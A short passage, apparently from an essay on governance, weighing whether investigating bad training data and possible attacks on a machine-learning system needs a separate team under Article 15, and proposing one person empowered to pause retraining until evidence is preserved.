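These arguments are largely compatible. The case for separation is strongest for work that depends on understanding an attacker, such as threat modelling and the later stages of an investigation. It is weak for the first response, when the engineer has 300 false verdicts and no explanation. None of these texts requires two teams, and Article 15 gives both duties to the same provider. A company could therefore have one person take all reports of bad data, with the authority to stop retraining until somebody has copied the evidence, and bring in specialists once there is some sign of the cause. The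 drawback is that fixing every ordinary fault would have to wait for the copy, and most copies would be unnecessary.
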